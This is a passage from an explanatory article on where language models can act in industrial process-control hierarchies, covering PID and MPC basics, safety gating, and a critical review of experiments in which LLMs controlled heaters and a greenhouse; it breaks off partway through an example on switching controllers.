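# Language models in control of industrial processes: where in the control hierarchy they can safely act, and the evidence

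## What are the layers of industrial control, and where could a language model act?

Industrial process control is the engineering discipline of keeping temperatures, pressures, flows and liquid levels in a plant near the values at which the plant runs well. Refineries, chemical works, power stations, breweries and water treatment plants all depend on it. Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, dates the discipline to about 1920, when large continuous plants appeared and having one operator for each valve stopped being practical. The automation that replaced this arrangement is now layered, with fast, simple controllers at the bottom that move the equipment and slower ones above that set the targets for the fast ones.

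A large language model (LLM) is a machine-learning system that takes text as input and generates text in reply. Ordinary software can connect the model to a plant by translating its replies into commands for machines. The control layer that receives a command determines what the command can do and how much harm a wrong command could cause.

### One heated tank, from sensor to schedule

In a simple example, liquid flows continuously through a tank that feeds a reactor, and an electric heater warms the liquid to 80 °C. A sensor measures the temperature and a transmitter sends the reading on. The heater is the actuator, the device that acts on the process. King, in *Practical Process Control Part 1*, an introduction for chemical engineers, names control valves as the main kind of actuator, with variable-speed drives and dampers among the others.

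The 80 °C is the setpoint, the target value that a controller tries to hold. A disturbance is any change the controller didn't make that pushes the temperature away from the setpoint, such as colder feed or a faster flow. Control is needed mostly because of disturbances. Skogestad teaches students that control is the active use of the inputs to counteract disturbances, so that the outputs stay close to their setpoints.

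The lowest controller on the tank is a PID loop, which King describes as the basis of almost all regulatory control for around 85 years. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative:

u = u₀ + K_P · e + K_I · ∫e dt + K_D · de/dt

Here u is the heater power, u₀ a base value, and e the error, which is the setpoint minus the measured temperature. An engineer tunes the three constants. Suppose K_P is 5 percentage points of heater power per degree, and the feed turns colder, so that holding 80 °C takes 60% power instead of 50%. With the proportional term alone, the controller supplies the extra ten points only while the tank is 2 °C too cold, so the temperature settles near 78 °C. Controllers of the 1920s had this flaw, and operators corrected the base value by hand. The integral term makes this correction automatically by adding power for as long as any error remains. The derivative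 term reacts to how fast the error is changing.

Such a loop can run in a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeats its control logic in fixed cycles. PLCs are strongest at sequences and on/off logic. For more complex continuous processes, King suggests the distributed control system (DCS), which can run a much wider range of control algorithms. The operator watches the loop on a display called the human-machine interface, which shows the reading, the setpoint and the heater power. The operator can also use it to enter a new setpoint or control the heater by hand.

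Engineers often score a loop by its integral absolute error (IAE), the absolute deviation from target summed over time. Say a slug of cold feed reaches the tank and the sensor gives these readings, one minute apart: 80.0, 78.0, 77.0, 78.5, 80.5 and 80.0 °C. The absolute errors are 0, 2, 3, 1.5, 0.5 and 0, so

IAE ≈ (0 + 2 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 0) × 1 min = 7 °C·min

A lower IAE is better. It uses absolute errors because, with signed errors, the half degree of overshoot would cancel part of the earlier shortfall and reduce the total to 6 °C·min. IAE measures control quality but is a poor measure of danger, since seven minutes at 81 °C and one minute at 87 °C both give an IAE of 7 °C·min.

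Someone or something has to choose the 80 °C in the first place. That is the work of the supervisory layer, which typically makes a decision every few minutes. Many plants use model predictive control (MPC) here, a controller that repeatedly optimises its next moves over a mathematical model of the plant. For one variable, the cost function that Skogestad gives for MPC reduces to

J = Σ [ q · (y_k − y_s)² + r · (Δu_k)² ]

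In the example, y_k could be the predicted reactor temperature at step k, y_s its target, and Δu_k the change in the tank's setpoint at that step. A large q makes the controller track the target more closely, and a large r makes it change the setpoint by smaller amounts. The MPC finds the sequence of moves that gives the lowest J within stated limits, such as a maximum heater power. It carries out the first move, takes new measurements and solves the problem again. Because the MPC only adjusts setpoints, it depends entirely on the loops underneath, as would an LLM in the same position. King warns that MPC can become an expensive mistake where those loops are poor.

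Above MPC, some plants have an optimisation layer that minimises the cost of feed and energy minus the value of the product. According to Skogestad, most of industry has no such layer, and people do the optimising by hand or engineers build it into the control layer. Decisions about what to make and when sit above the optimisation layer. The time scales in the table come from *Control structure design for complete chemical plants* (Skogestad, 2004), except for the field devices, which work continuously, and the top row, which comes from the chapter *The Control and Optimization Hierarchy* in the textbook *Process Control*.

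| Layer | Decision for the heated tank | Typical time scale | Where the decision is made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate planning | How much of the product the company wants this quarter | Weeks to a quarter | Head office, often with linear programming |
| Scheduling | Which product the line makes, and when | Weeks | Planning staff and software |
| Site-wide optimisation | How much feed and energy this unit gets | Days | Planning staff and software |
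| Local optimisation | The most profitable temperature and throughput | Hours | Process computer, or an engineer |
| Supervisory | Whether the setpoint should be 80 or 82 °C | Minutes | DCS, or a process computer running MPC |
| Regulatory | How much heater power holds the setpoint | Seconds | PLC or DCS |
| Field devices | None: they measure temperature and deliver heat | Continuous | Sensor, transmitter, heater |

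The boundaries between layers are less fixed than they look in a table. AIChE's *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016) uses only four tiers, and King allows for automatic optimisation as often as every minute.

The layers run at different speeds by design. After a change of setpoint, a simple loop with time constant τ has covered a share 1 − e^(−t/τ) of the distance by time t, which is 63% after one time constant and 98% after four. If τ is one minute for the tank, a supervisor that waits four minutes between changes acts after the tank has settled, while one that acts every minute reacts to an unfinished response. The algebra of two nested loops also gives a ratio of four. If τ₁ is the time constant of the outer loop and τ₂ that of the inner, their combined behaviour depends on the roots of τ₁τ₂s² + τ₁s + 1 = 0, which are free of oscillation only if τ₁ is at least 4τ₂. Skogestad therefore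 recommends a ratio between 4 and 10, and reports that at about 3 or less the layers begin to interfere with each other. By this standard, a decision-maker that needs ten seconds to answer is far too slow for many regulatory loops but fast enough for the supervisory layer.

In current practice, LLMs mostly sit higher than either. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in 2025. The guidance uses the Purdue model, a common scheme of numbered levels: sensors and actuators at level 0, PLCs at 1, the DCS and operator displays at 2, site-wide systems at 3, and business networks at 4 and 5. According to the guidance, predictive machine learning is typically used at levels 0 to 3 and LLMs at levels 4 and 5, where they may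 work on data exported from the plant. Letting an LLM choose the tank's setpoint would move it at least two levels below its usual place.

### Why interlocks and the safety instrumented system stand apart

Engineers use interlocks and safety instrumented systems, not the layers in the table, to stop the plant in an emergency.

An interlock is fixed logic that blocks or forces an action when a stated condition holds. On the tank, an interlock might switch off the heater whenever the liquid level falls below the heating element. It doesn't hold a setpoint or optimise anything. Interlocks can run in the same PLC or DCS as the control loops, but a safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and actuators, which are used only to bring the plant to a safe state.

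The shutdown system needs duplicate hardware so that it still works when part of the control loop fails. Suppose the tank's temperature sensor sticks at 75 °C. The PID controller now sees a permanent error of 5 °C, so its integral term keeps growing and the heater goes to full power. An interlock set to trip at 95 °C never trips if it reads the same sensor, and the MPC and the operator's display also receive the false reading. A second sensor with its own logic and its own breaker on the heater supply still works because it shares nothing with the failed loop. The separate logic can run on a PLC, and King notes that PLCs are often the core of emergency shutdown systems. The shutdown PLC must do no other work, and it must meet a stated reliability level on the scale that safety standards define.

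The same separation contains an LLM's errors, but only if the model cannot change the trip point or switch off the trip. CISA lists safety-process bypasses among the risks of bringing AI into plants, and advises that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

A safety instrumented system also responds only to hazards that engineers foresaw and assigned a trip point. It would not respond to a setpoint of 86 °C that ruins a week's product without endangering anyone. Each trip also stops production, so a controller that keeps causing trips is a bad one even if nobody is hurt.

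### Delay, variation and numbers written as text

A PID controller computes a simple formula at fixed time intervals. An LLM differs from it in several ways that matter in a plant. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of LLMs in control systems, describes most of these differences in control engineering terms.

A language model takes a varying amount of time to answer. Du and Chan place LLM decisions on a scale of seconds to minutes and consider millisecond feedback infeasible. An answer that takes twenty seconds is based on the state of the tank twenty seconds earlier. The last value stays in force until the next answer arrives, and a failed call to the model extends that wait.

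The same prompt can also produce different answers because, as CISA explains, LLM engineers usually build randomness into text generation. One successful trial on a set of plant readings is therefore weak evidence that the next trial on the same readings will succeed. Engineers have to run each test repeatedly and count the failures.

An LLM also generates numbers as tokens, which are short pieces of text, so it treats a setpoint of 82.5 °C like any other string of characters. This causes some loss of precision, which hardly matters on a tank. The worse problem is that a small error in the text can be a huge error in temperature, as when a missing decimal point turns 82.5 into 825.

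Text does have advantages higher up the hierarchy. Xia, Jazdi and colleagues (2024), in *Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Models*, give the example of a bit that flips from 0 to 1. In a PLC program, this means that a motor is on. At a higher control level it means that transport of a workpiece has begun, and in production planning that a logistics task has started. In their system, conventional software turns such changes into timestamped sentences at the right level of meaning. The LLM reads these sentences and, without controlling any voltage directly, replies with a short reason and a function call that names an action and its parameters, such as a conveyor, a direction and a number of seconds.

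To estimate how much harm a wrong number can do, Du and Chan split the model's output into an ideal value and an error, θ = θ* + δ. If the controller underneath responds smoothly to θ, its output is off by at most a constant times δ. On the tank, a setpoint that is 2 °C too high immediately adds ten points of heater power through the proportional term, and the tank ends up 2 °C too warm. A stable loop with a small input error therefore stays near where it should be. But this keeps the harm small only if δ is limited, and Du and Chan give only a probability that the error exceeds a given size, explicitly allowing that rare errors may be very large. They call the result a design template and not a theorem. That seems right, because to use it an engineer would have to know how often a particular model on a particular plant makes a large error, such as writing 825.

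### Three arrangements for a model on a plant

In the most direct arrangement, the model controls the actuator with no PID loop in between. It receives the temperature and outputs a heater power, say 62%. Du and Chan call this an in-loop policy and rank it as the tightest coupling to the plant, with the weakest guarantees. Delay weakens the control loop itself, because the heater stays at 62% until the next answer arrives, whatever the temperature does.

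A model can instead supervise a numerical controller. The model outputs a setpoint, such as 82 °C, and the PID loop adjusts the heater to reach it. If the controller is an MPC, the model might choose its limits or operating mode. If no answer arrives, the PID loop keeps correcting for disturbances to hold the last setpoint. This is a large improvement over direct control when the model is slow to answer, but it doesn't protect against a bad setpoint. If the model wrongly sets 95 °C, a well-tuned PID loop will bring the tank to 95 °C quickly and accurately. Some supervisory designs also let the model change the tuning constants, which is riskier than letting it change the setpoint because badly chosen constants can make the loop itself unstable.

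The remaining arrangement puts the model above a deterministic layer, meaning conventional software that gives the same output for the same input and state. The model only proposes actions, and a part of that layer called the gate admits, alters or blocks each one before it reaches the plant. A gate for the tank could require every setpoint to lie between 70 and 85 °C and to differ from the last one by no more than 2 °C. More elaborate gates first try the action on a plant simulator. The two temperature limits would block the 825 but admit a setpoint of 81 °C on a day when 79 °C was right, because a gate applies only the rules that somebody thought to write.

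Supervision concerns the kind of command the model issues, while gating concerns whether a given command goes ahead, so the two combine easily. For example, with the tank at 80 °C, the model proposes 84 °C, the gate lowers this to 82 °C, and the PID loop brings the tank there. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) uses this arrangement for distillation, and Du and Chan recommend the same order in general, with a safety filter between the model and a fast inner loop. A gate can also sit below a model that commands actuators directly, where it blocks forbidden heater powers but does not make the loop any faster.

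LLMs can also be used in control engineering outside these layers, to write PLC code or help design a controller. Engineers can verify the result before it runs, and the LLM takes no part in decisions once the verified code is running. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) survey this kind of work in *When control meets large language models* and regard the models as adding to human capability, not replacing it.

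Besides the three arrangements, there is advisory mode, in which the model recommends and a person decides whether to act. The proposed 84 °C appears on the operator's display, and the operator enters it, enters something else or ignores it. This works only for decisions slow enough for a person to think about, which in practice means the supervisory layer and above. A gate can also screen out impossible proposals before the operator sees them. An operator is no substitute for a deterministic layer, because the operator may accept a recommendation one day and reject the same one another day. But an operator may also notice a problem that no gate has a rule for, such as the smell of hot insulation.

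## What happens when a language model sets the actuators directly?

When a language model replaces the PID loop, engineers can use control theory to estimate how much its slow responses will degrade control before running an experiment.

### The price of a late answer

Suppose the heater power goes up by one percentage point. In the simplest useful description of a process, nothing happens for a delay of θ seconds. The temperature then climbs along an exponential curve with time constant τ until it is K degrees higher. (Here θ is a delay, no longer the model's output.) Engineers often control such a process with a PI controller, which is a PID controller without the derivative term:

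u = u₀ + K_c · (e + (1/τ_I) · ∫e dt)

Skogestad's tuning rule sets the two constants of the controller from the three numbers that describe the process:

K_c = τ / (2Kθ) and τ_I = min(τ, 8θ)

A long delay makes K_c small. The controller has to make small corrections because their effects show up late, and a large correction would keep adding power after the tank had received enough.

Now let colder feed take away the equivalent of one percentage point of heater power, permanently. Once the tank is back at its setpoint, the integral term alone must be supplying exactly one extra point:

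1 = (K_c / τ_I) · ∫e dt, so ∫e dt = τ_I / K_c

This integrated error equals the IAE if the temperature returns to the setpoint without crossing it.

With K = 1 °C per point, τ = 120 s and a delay θ of 2 s, K_c is 30 and τ_I is 16 s, so the integrated error is about 0.53 °C·s. If a language model needs another 30 s to answer, the delay rises to 32 s. K_c then falls to 1.875, τ_I rises to 120 s, and the integrated error is 64 °C·s, or 120 times as large. The increase is this steep because the integrated error, τ_I/K_c, grows with the square of the delay while θ is below τ/8. It equals 16Kθ²/τ in that range, and 2Kθ above it, where the growth is linear.

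This rule is for PI controllers, and a language model that predicted the process well might beat it. But no feedback controller can counteract a disturbance before its correction reaches the process. If the disturbance is equivalent to losing d points of power, the temperature falls by K · d · (1 − e^(−θ/τ)) during the delay. For a ten-point loss, the drop is 0.17 °C with a delay of 2 s and 2.3 °C with a delay of 32 s. The actual delay can be longer, because a disturbance that arrives just after the model has received its readings doesn't appear in them until the next cycle.

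The important quantity is therefore the ratio of delay to time constant. In a process with a time constant of one hour, the same ten-point change moves the temperature by less than 0.1 °C in 32 s. Some rooms, greenhouses and large heated tanks are slow enough for this. Many flows and pressures settle within seconds, so a disturbance would have its full effect before the first correction. Slowness alone isn't always sufficient, because a reactor that produces more heat as it gets hotter can become impossible to stabilise with a PI controller if the delay is too long. In their survey, Du and Chan similarly consider direct control suitable only rarely, on slow plants that tolerate latency, and mainly as a way to test what a model can do unaided.

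### Early trials on a building and a heater

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models for Industrial Control* (2023), Song and colleagues put past examples into GPT-4's prompt and had it directly control a building's heating and cooling. *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2024) reports that GPT-4 matched or beat reinforcement learning in this experiment. In reinforcement learning, a controller learns from rewards by trial and error. The result doesn't show that GPT-4 would match a well-tuned PID loop.

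Vyas and Mercangöz of Imperial College London ran their own test on real hardware, using the TCLab, a small heater kit built around an Arduino microcontroller. The task was to act as a thermostat for 40 minutes, switching the heater off above 27 °C and on below 25 °C. They divided the work among three agents, each a language model with its own role and instructions. An operator agent chose on or off, a validator agent checked the choice against the rule, and a reprompter agent sent a wrong choice back for correction.

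Correction helped the weaker models a good deal. GPT-3.5 followed the rule in 60% of its decisions at first and in 85% after reprompting, while GPT-4o started at 99.6% and had little room to improve. GPT-3.5 still kept the temperature in the band for longer than GPT-4o, spending 949 of the 2,400 seconds outside it, against 1,174. GPT-4 did worst, with 1,337 seconds outside the band, although it was right 96% of the time after correction. Vyas and Mercangöz attribute this to GPT-4's slow answers. It made only 128 decisions in 40 minutes, about one every 19 seconds, and the heater stayed in its previous state until each new answer arrived.

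Speed can't explain the whole ranking, though, because GPT-4o was the fastest and most accurate of the four and still ranked below GPT-3.5. With one result per model, a different starting temperature or a draught might account for the difference. The study also has no ordinary thermostat for comparison. Heat left in the device pushes the temperature past 27 °C after any controller switches the heater off, so some of those 949 seconds are due to the heater rather than GPT-3.5.

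Vyas and Mercangöz declare GPT-4o-mini the best controller based on a misleading score, the average deviation from the middle of the temperature band. Its average was only 0.077 °C, but the temperature was outside the band, at least 1 °C from the middle, for 931 seconds. That time alone would bring an average of absolute deviations to at least 0.39 °C, so the published figure must be a signed average, in which time spent too hot cancels time spent too cold.

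### Two heaters against a PID controller

A year later, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, set a harder task and added the missing baseline. They placed two TCLab kits apart and pointed a fan at one throughout the experiment to imitate a degraded heater. The controller had to hold the average of the two temperatures at a setpoint by choosing each heater's power.

Each decision went through a sequence of agents:

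1. An action agent received the temperatures, the present powers and the physical constants of the heaters. It proposed two powers to apply for the next 30 seconds, with the temperatures it expected at the end.
2. A temperature validation agent accepted the proposal only if it would bring the average closer to the setpoint. Otherwise three reprompting agents went to work. One predicted the temperatures after 30 seconds, and the other two revised the power of one heater each.
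3. A power validation agent checked that both powers lay between 0 and 0.3 W, and another reprompting agent repaired them if they did not.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, the software applied the best action available.

The last step makes this safeguard weaker than it may appear. In Vyas and Mercangöz's general design, a conservative fallback or a human takes over when the rounds run out, but in the two-heater test, by their description, the best proposal so far goes to the plant.

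On the hardware, the agents took 34 seconds per decision on average and up to 73, which is longer than their 30-second planning horizon. It is also long compared with the heaters' time constant of roughly 105 seconds, calculated from the constants in the prompt: each heater has a heat capacity of 2 J/°C and loses about 0.019 W/°C near 32 °C. The tank with τ = 120 s is therefore a fair stand-in for this experiment.

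Delays also led to further delays. The heaters kept running at their old powers while the agents were generating a response, so the temperatures drifted from those in the first prompt. Vyas and Mercangöz found that the conflicting readings led to more rounds of reprompting, which took more time.

They also found the hardware runs hard to reproduce because starting temperatures, room conditions and response times varied. For most of the comparison, they therefore wrote a Python simulator of the two heaters and paused it while the agents worked out the next 30-second move. Decisions took 12 seconds on average and 93 at the longest. The pause kept these delays from affecting the simulated heaters, but a real tank can't be paused while an agent decides.

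The published errors are below. The mean absolute error is the IAE divided by the length of the run, and the root-mean-square (RMS) error gives extra weight to large deviations.

| Controller | Plant | Mean absolute error (°C) | RMS error (°C) | Reprompts (temperature / power) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | Hardware | 0.76 | 1.14 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | Hardware | 1.03 | 1.26 | 39 / 20 |
| PID | Simulator | 0.21 | 0.33 | – |
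| GPT-3.5 | Simulator | 0.62 | 1.01 | 19 / 0 |
| GPT-4o | Simulator | 0.82 | 1.27 | 32 / 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Simulator | 1.29 | 1.74 | 13 / 0 |
| LLaMA 3.2 | Simulator | 1.88 | 2.17 | 3 / 9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | Simulator | 2.12 | 2.45 | 2 / 6 |

### Is that "similar performance"?

In their abstract, Vyas and Mercangöz claim "similar performance" to classical PID control. On hardware, GPT-3.5's mean absolute error was 35% higher than the PID controller's and its RMS error 11% higher, which could be called similar on a generous reading. In the simulator, however, GPT-3.5 had three times the PID controller's error on both measures, and it was the best of the five models. GPT-4o had about four times the PID controller's mean absolute error, and the larger LLaMA model ten times.

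The simulator paused while the language models computed their responses, so their slowness, which was their main handicap, no longer mattered. GPT-3.5's mean absolute error fell from 1.03 to 0.62 °C. The PID controller's error fell by even more, although pausing gave it no advantage. Most of GPT-3.5's improvement therefore probably came from the simulator's cleaner conditions, and the remaining gap between the two came from poor decisions rather than delay.

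Other features of the experiment make even the hardware result hard to rely on. The researchers report one figure for each set-up and no spread, on equipment that they found hard to reproduce. They do not describe how they tuned the PID controller, and a badly tuned one is easy to match. The fan never stopped and the setpoint never changed, so the controllers never had to handle a sudden disturbance mid-run, when a delay does the most damage.

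The abstract also cites an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to find out what it contributes, as evidence that the reprompting loop is critical. For the two heaters, however, the paper reports only the number of reprompts and no error for a run without them. The counts don't establish whether the loop is critical. The LLaMA models had the fewest temperature reprompts and the largest errors, perhaps because their validation agents let bad proposals through. The 2024 study did measure accuracy before and after reprompting, but its validator could look up the right answer in a two-line rule.

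The paper reproduces some of the poor decisions in full. In one, the model gave both heaters 0.25 W although one was already hotter, which heated that one further. In another, it left out heat loss. It calculated that 0.291 W for 30 seconds is 8.73 J, enough to warm a 2 J/°C heater by more than 4 °C, but most of that heat escapes at these temperatures. Vyas and Mercangöz compared a series of model predictions with a proper solution of the heat equation and found them 0.09 °C too high after 3 seconds and 3.3 °C too high after 30.

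In the remaining example, which is the worst, the model tried to cover 30 seconds in a single calculation step, subtracted watts from joules and left out the heater's power. It also multiplied 2 by 12.46 and got 20.86. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are old models, and a current one would be unlikely to make that multiplication error. But newer models don't necessarily remove the delay, because many of them get better answers by reasoning for longer.

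Vyas and Mercangöz are more careful in their conclusion than in their abstract. In the conclusion, they call PID control optimal for loops where latency matters and see language models mainly in supervisory or advisory roles.

### A faster model

A smaller model that runs on a computer at the plant can reduce the ratio of delay to time constant. In *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-1.5B to control the temperature of a simulated room. Vyas and Mercangöz are among the co-authors, so this study is not independent of the heater studies.

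The model chose among five actions, from strong cooling to strong heating. A short table of expert rules defined the correct choice, such as strong cooling above a safety limit, or continuing to heat until the room reaches its target. Training began with 5,000 worked examples from a much larger model. In the main stage, the small model produced eight answers to each situation, and the training favoured those that scored above the group's average. An answer that matched the rule earned 1 point, and one that heated when the rule required cooling lost 0.75.

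Training raised agreement with the rules from 39.5% to 91.5%. The 91.5% figure comes from 30 simulated runs of 500 steps each, and individual runs ranged from 86.3% to 100%. In a separate comparison on 1,500 samples, the small model agreed with the rules 96.7% of the time and averaged 3.84 seconds per decision. GPT-4o agreed 93.1% of the time and averaged 4.5 seconds, while the large model DeepSeek-V3 agreed 98.5% of the time and averaged 6.28 seconds.

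By the formula above, cutting the response time from 30 seconds to 3.84 would reduce the integrated error on the two-minute tank from 64 to about 4.5 °C·s, still more than eight times the 0.53 °C·s of the loop without a language model. The simulation didn't test the effect of this delay, because the room's state advanced only after the model returned an action. Wang and colleagues report only mean latency and say the slowest responses still need to be measured.

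The validator is a bigger problem. At each step, conventional software works out the action that the expert rules prescribe and executes the model's proposal only if it matches. If it doesn't match, a second small model writes a hint and the first one tries again. When the attempts run out, the software executes the prescribed action. The executed command is therefore always the one the rules prescribe, so the published algorithm, taken literally, would control the room in exactly the same way without the language model.

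Wang and colleagues present the close match between the model's temperature curve and the rule-based controller's as a finding, but with this validator a close match was almost inevitable. The 91.5% indicates how well a small model can learn a table of rules. It isn't evidence that the model can control a room, and the study has no PID or MPC baseline to help judge this.

One of their stress tests may be more informative. When they renamed the unit of heating power from Q to F, agreement with the rules dropped to 74.1%, yet the temperature stayed in its target range for 95% of the steps. Many departures from the rules were therefore harmless if the model's own choices controlled the room's temperature in that test, but if the fallback was active, the 95% result is due to the rules.

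The design is meant to let engineers change a control policy by rewriting plain-language instructions. With this validator, they would also have to write the new policy as code, and that code could itself serve as a controller that responds immediately and consistently. Wang and colleagues plan to replace the rule table with a predictive simulator, which would at least let the model take correct actions that no written rule covers.

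### A slower plant with stronger baselines

The other way to improve the ratio is to choose a slower process. For *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control*, Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025) built a miniature greenhouse, a sealed 50 × 50 × 60 cm box with a live plant, a 100 W heater and fans, and recorded the temperature once a minute. Even a model that needs half a minute can answer before the next reading.

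Several versions of a GPT-4o controller set the greenhouse's heater and fan directly. One received only a prompt with the current, outside and target temperatures. Another could also look up past operating data. The rest could test candidate settings on a predictive model of the greenhouse before choosing. The experiment compared them with an MPC and a reinforcement-learning controller trained for 100,000 steps in simulation. As the table shows, these are stronger baselines than those in the other experiments.

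| Experiment | Model in control | Plant | Baseline | Repetition | Did the plant wait for the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One heater, 2024 | Four GPT models | Real laboratory kit | None | One result per model | No |
| Two heaters, hardware, 2025 | GPT-3.5 | Real laboratory kit | PID, tuning not described | One result | No |
| Two heaters, simulator, 2025 | Three GPT and two LLaMA models | Simulated | PID, tuning not described | One result per model | Yes |
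| Greenhouse, 2025 | GPT-4o | Real miniature greenhouse | MPC and reinforcement learning | Number of repeat runs not stated | No |
| Room, 2026 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Simulated | The rules that also validate | 30 runs of 500 steps | Yes |

The MPC had the lowest tracking error, and the reinforcement-learning controller's was slightly higher. The GPT-4o versions' error varied widely with their prompts and tools. The best of them followed the target about as well as the MPC but used the heater and fan more. When the researchers discouraged actuator use, GPT-4o used the heater and fan less without tracking noticeably worse. The reinforcement-learning controller had kept the fan on almost constantly, with the heater working against it, and it lost some accuracy when it had to use them less.

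This is the best evidence so far that a language model can hold a temperature on real equipment, but it does not show which controller is best. The temperature sensor was only accurate to ±0.5 °C, and Rasheed and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to say that any controller beat the others. They also list eleven configurations of the GPT-4o controller against two of the MPC, so the best GPT-4o result will look good partly by luck, especially with a sensor this coarse.

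The MPC was not as strong as it could have been, either. It used a linear model of the greenhouse, while some GPT-4o versions could use two more accurate ones. It also calculated a continuous fan speed that the software rounded to on or off, so the greenhouse received commands the optimiser had never evaluated. The paper's discussion and one of its figure captions contradict each other on whether the MPC still tracked well once actuator use was penalised.

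GPT-4o was clearly convenient. It needed no training and little knowledge of control, and an operator could ask it in one sentence to use the fan less. For a hobby greenhouse, that convenience may justify some loss of accuracy.

Du and Chan's example of a language model in direct control is a greenhouse benchmark of GPT-4o, *Large Language Models for Control* (2025). The same three researchers published it a month after the paper discussed above. In both papers they tested the same kinds of version, with a prompt alone, with past data or with predictions, so the two should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

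A worked example in *Large Language Models for Control* gives a good view of how such a controller decides. The greenhouse was at 27 °C, the target was 30 °C, and the instructions were to use the fan as little as possible and then to match the target accurately. GPT-4o tried four heater settings on a predictive model, all with the fan off:

| Heater setting | Predicted temperature (°C) | Distance from target (°C) |
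|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.80 | 3.20 |
| 0.5 | 28.43 | 1.57 |
| 0.8 | 28.93 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 30.08 | 0.08 |

The model chose 0.8 and gave as its reason that this setting brought the temperature closest to 30 °C, but full power came closer in its own predictions. It added that full power could overshoot and require cooling, but the predicted overshoot was 0.08 °C, far below what the sensor in the companion study could detect. A few lines of ordinary code that picked the smallest distance from the target would have chosen full power.

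## How can a language model supervise a numerical controller?

When a language model supervises a numerical controller, the controller does calculations such as choosing the heater power in the greenhouse, and the language model only changes the controller's settings. How safe this is depends mostly on which settings the language model can change.

### The settings of an MPC and a PID controller

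A complete MPC problem adds a plant model and a set of limits to the cost function from the heated-tank example. To keep the example small, suppose that an MPC sets the tank's heater power directly, once every 30 seconds. Let y be the tank temperature and u the heater power, both as differences from normal operation at 80 °C and 50% power. At each step, the MPC minimises the same cost as before, with Δu_k now a change in heater power:

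J = Σ [ q · (y_k − y_s)² + r · (Δu_k)² ]

subject to

- the plant model: y_(k+1) = a · y_k + (1 − a) · K · u_k
- the limits on power: u_min ≤ u_k ≤ u_max and |Δu_k| ≤ Δu_max
- the limits on temperature: y_min ≤ y_k ≤ y_max

With K = 1 °C per percentage point and a time constant of 120 s, a is e^(−30/120), or about 0.78. These settings are numbers in a configuration, so a language model could in principle edit any of them.

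| Setting that the language model changes | What still holds | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint y_s | The limits, and the stability of a linear loop | The controller holds a wrong target accurately |
| Weights q and r | The limits, but stability only if engineers designed for it | Slow, jumpy or unstable control |
| Limits | Only the limits that other equipment enforces | Dangerous values become legal, or the problem has no solution |
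| Plant model, a and K | The limits on power | The temperature limits and stability both fail |
| PID gains | Limits on power outside the PID formula | The loop becomes unstable |

The setpoint is the safest of these to let the language model change. If the language model sets it to 95 °C while the MPC has an upper limit of 85 °C, the MPC keeps its planned temperatures at or below 85 °C.

Weights are harder to judge because some can destabilise the loop even when the plant model is perfect. This typically happens when the MPC predicts only a short way ahead and the plant first responds in the wrong direction. Engineers can design an MPC that stays stable for any positive weights, for example by requiring the predicted state to reach its target by the end of the horizon.

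The limits on power are the firmest, because software can cap any command at 100% whatever the plant is doing. A limit on temperature applies only to the temperature that the MPC predicts. If the real K is 1.2 but the plant model uses 1, a move meant to take the tank from 80 °C to 85 °C takes it to 86 °C.

Limits can also conflict with each other. Suppose the language model caps the heater at 55% to save energy and requires the tank to stay at or above 80 °C. If the feed then turns colder and holding 80 °C takes 60% power, the tank can reach only 75 °C, and the MPC's optimization problem has no solution. Engineers usually avoid this by softening the temperature limits, which lets the MPC violate them with a penalty in the cost function. The controller keeps running, but it no longer guarantees 80 °C.

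A hard temperature limit therefore holds only if the language model can't edit it, the plant model is accurate and the problem still has a solution. Allowing the language model to tighten limits but never loosen them prevents dangerous values, but a tightened limit can still create a contradiction, as the 55% cap did.

Letting a language model edit the plant model is riskier still. For example, an MPC with r = 0 that predicts only one step ahead picks the power that should bring the tank to its target temperature in 30 seconds. Each step then multiplies any deviation from the resting temperature by a · (1 − K/K_m), where K is the real gain and K_m is the gain in the plant model. When the two gains match, this factor is zero. If the language model lowers K_m to 0.4, the factor is −1.17, and the temperature swings above and below the resting temperature, 17% further each time, until the heater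 reaches its limits.

PID gains carry a similar risk. For the tank with a two-second delay, Skogestad's rule gave K_c = 30 and τ_I = 16 s. With that τ_I, the loop becomes unstable at a K_c of about 90, so a lost decimal point that turns 30.0 into 300 would destabilize it.

Du and Chan list references, constraints, gains and operating modes as parameters that a language model may set, and say that supervisory designs preserve the inner loop's stability. For gains, this holds only if every value the language model can set leaves the loop stable. A setpoint error adds a fixed amount of heater power, but an error in K_P is multiplied by e, which grows as the temperature moves away from its target, so engineers can't treat it as a disturbance of limited size.

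### Changing gains too often

Repeatedly switching between controllers can make a loop unstable, even if each controller is stable on its own. In an artificial example with two linked tanks, A and B, controller 1 makes the next error in A twice the present error in B and the next error in B zero. Controller 2 makes the next error in B twice the present error in A and the next error in A zero. Either controller alone removes any error within two steps.

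| Step | Controller 1 throughout | Alternating, starting with controller 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A 0 °C, B 1 °C | A 0 °C, B 1 °C |
| 1 | A 2 °C, B 0 °C | A 2 °C, B 0 °C |
| 2 | A 0 °C, B 0 °C | A 0 °C, B 4 °C |
| 3 | A 0 °C, B 0 °C | A 8 °C, B 0 °C |

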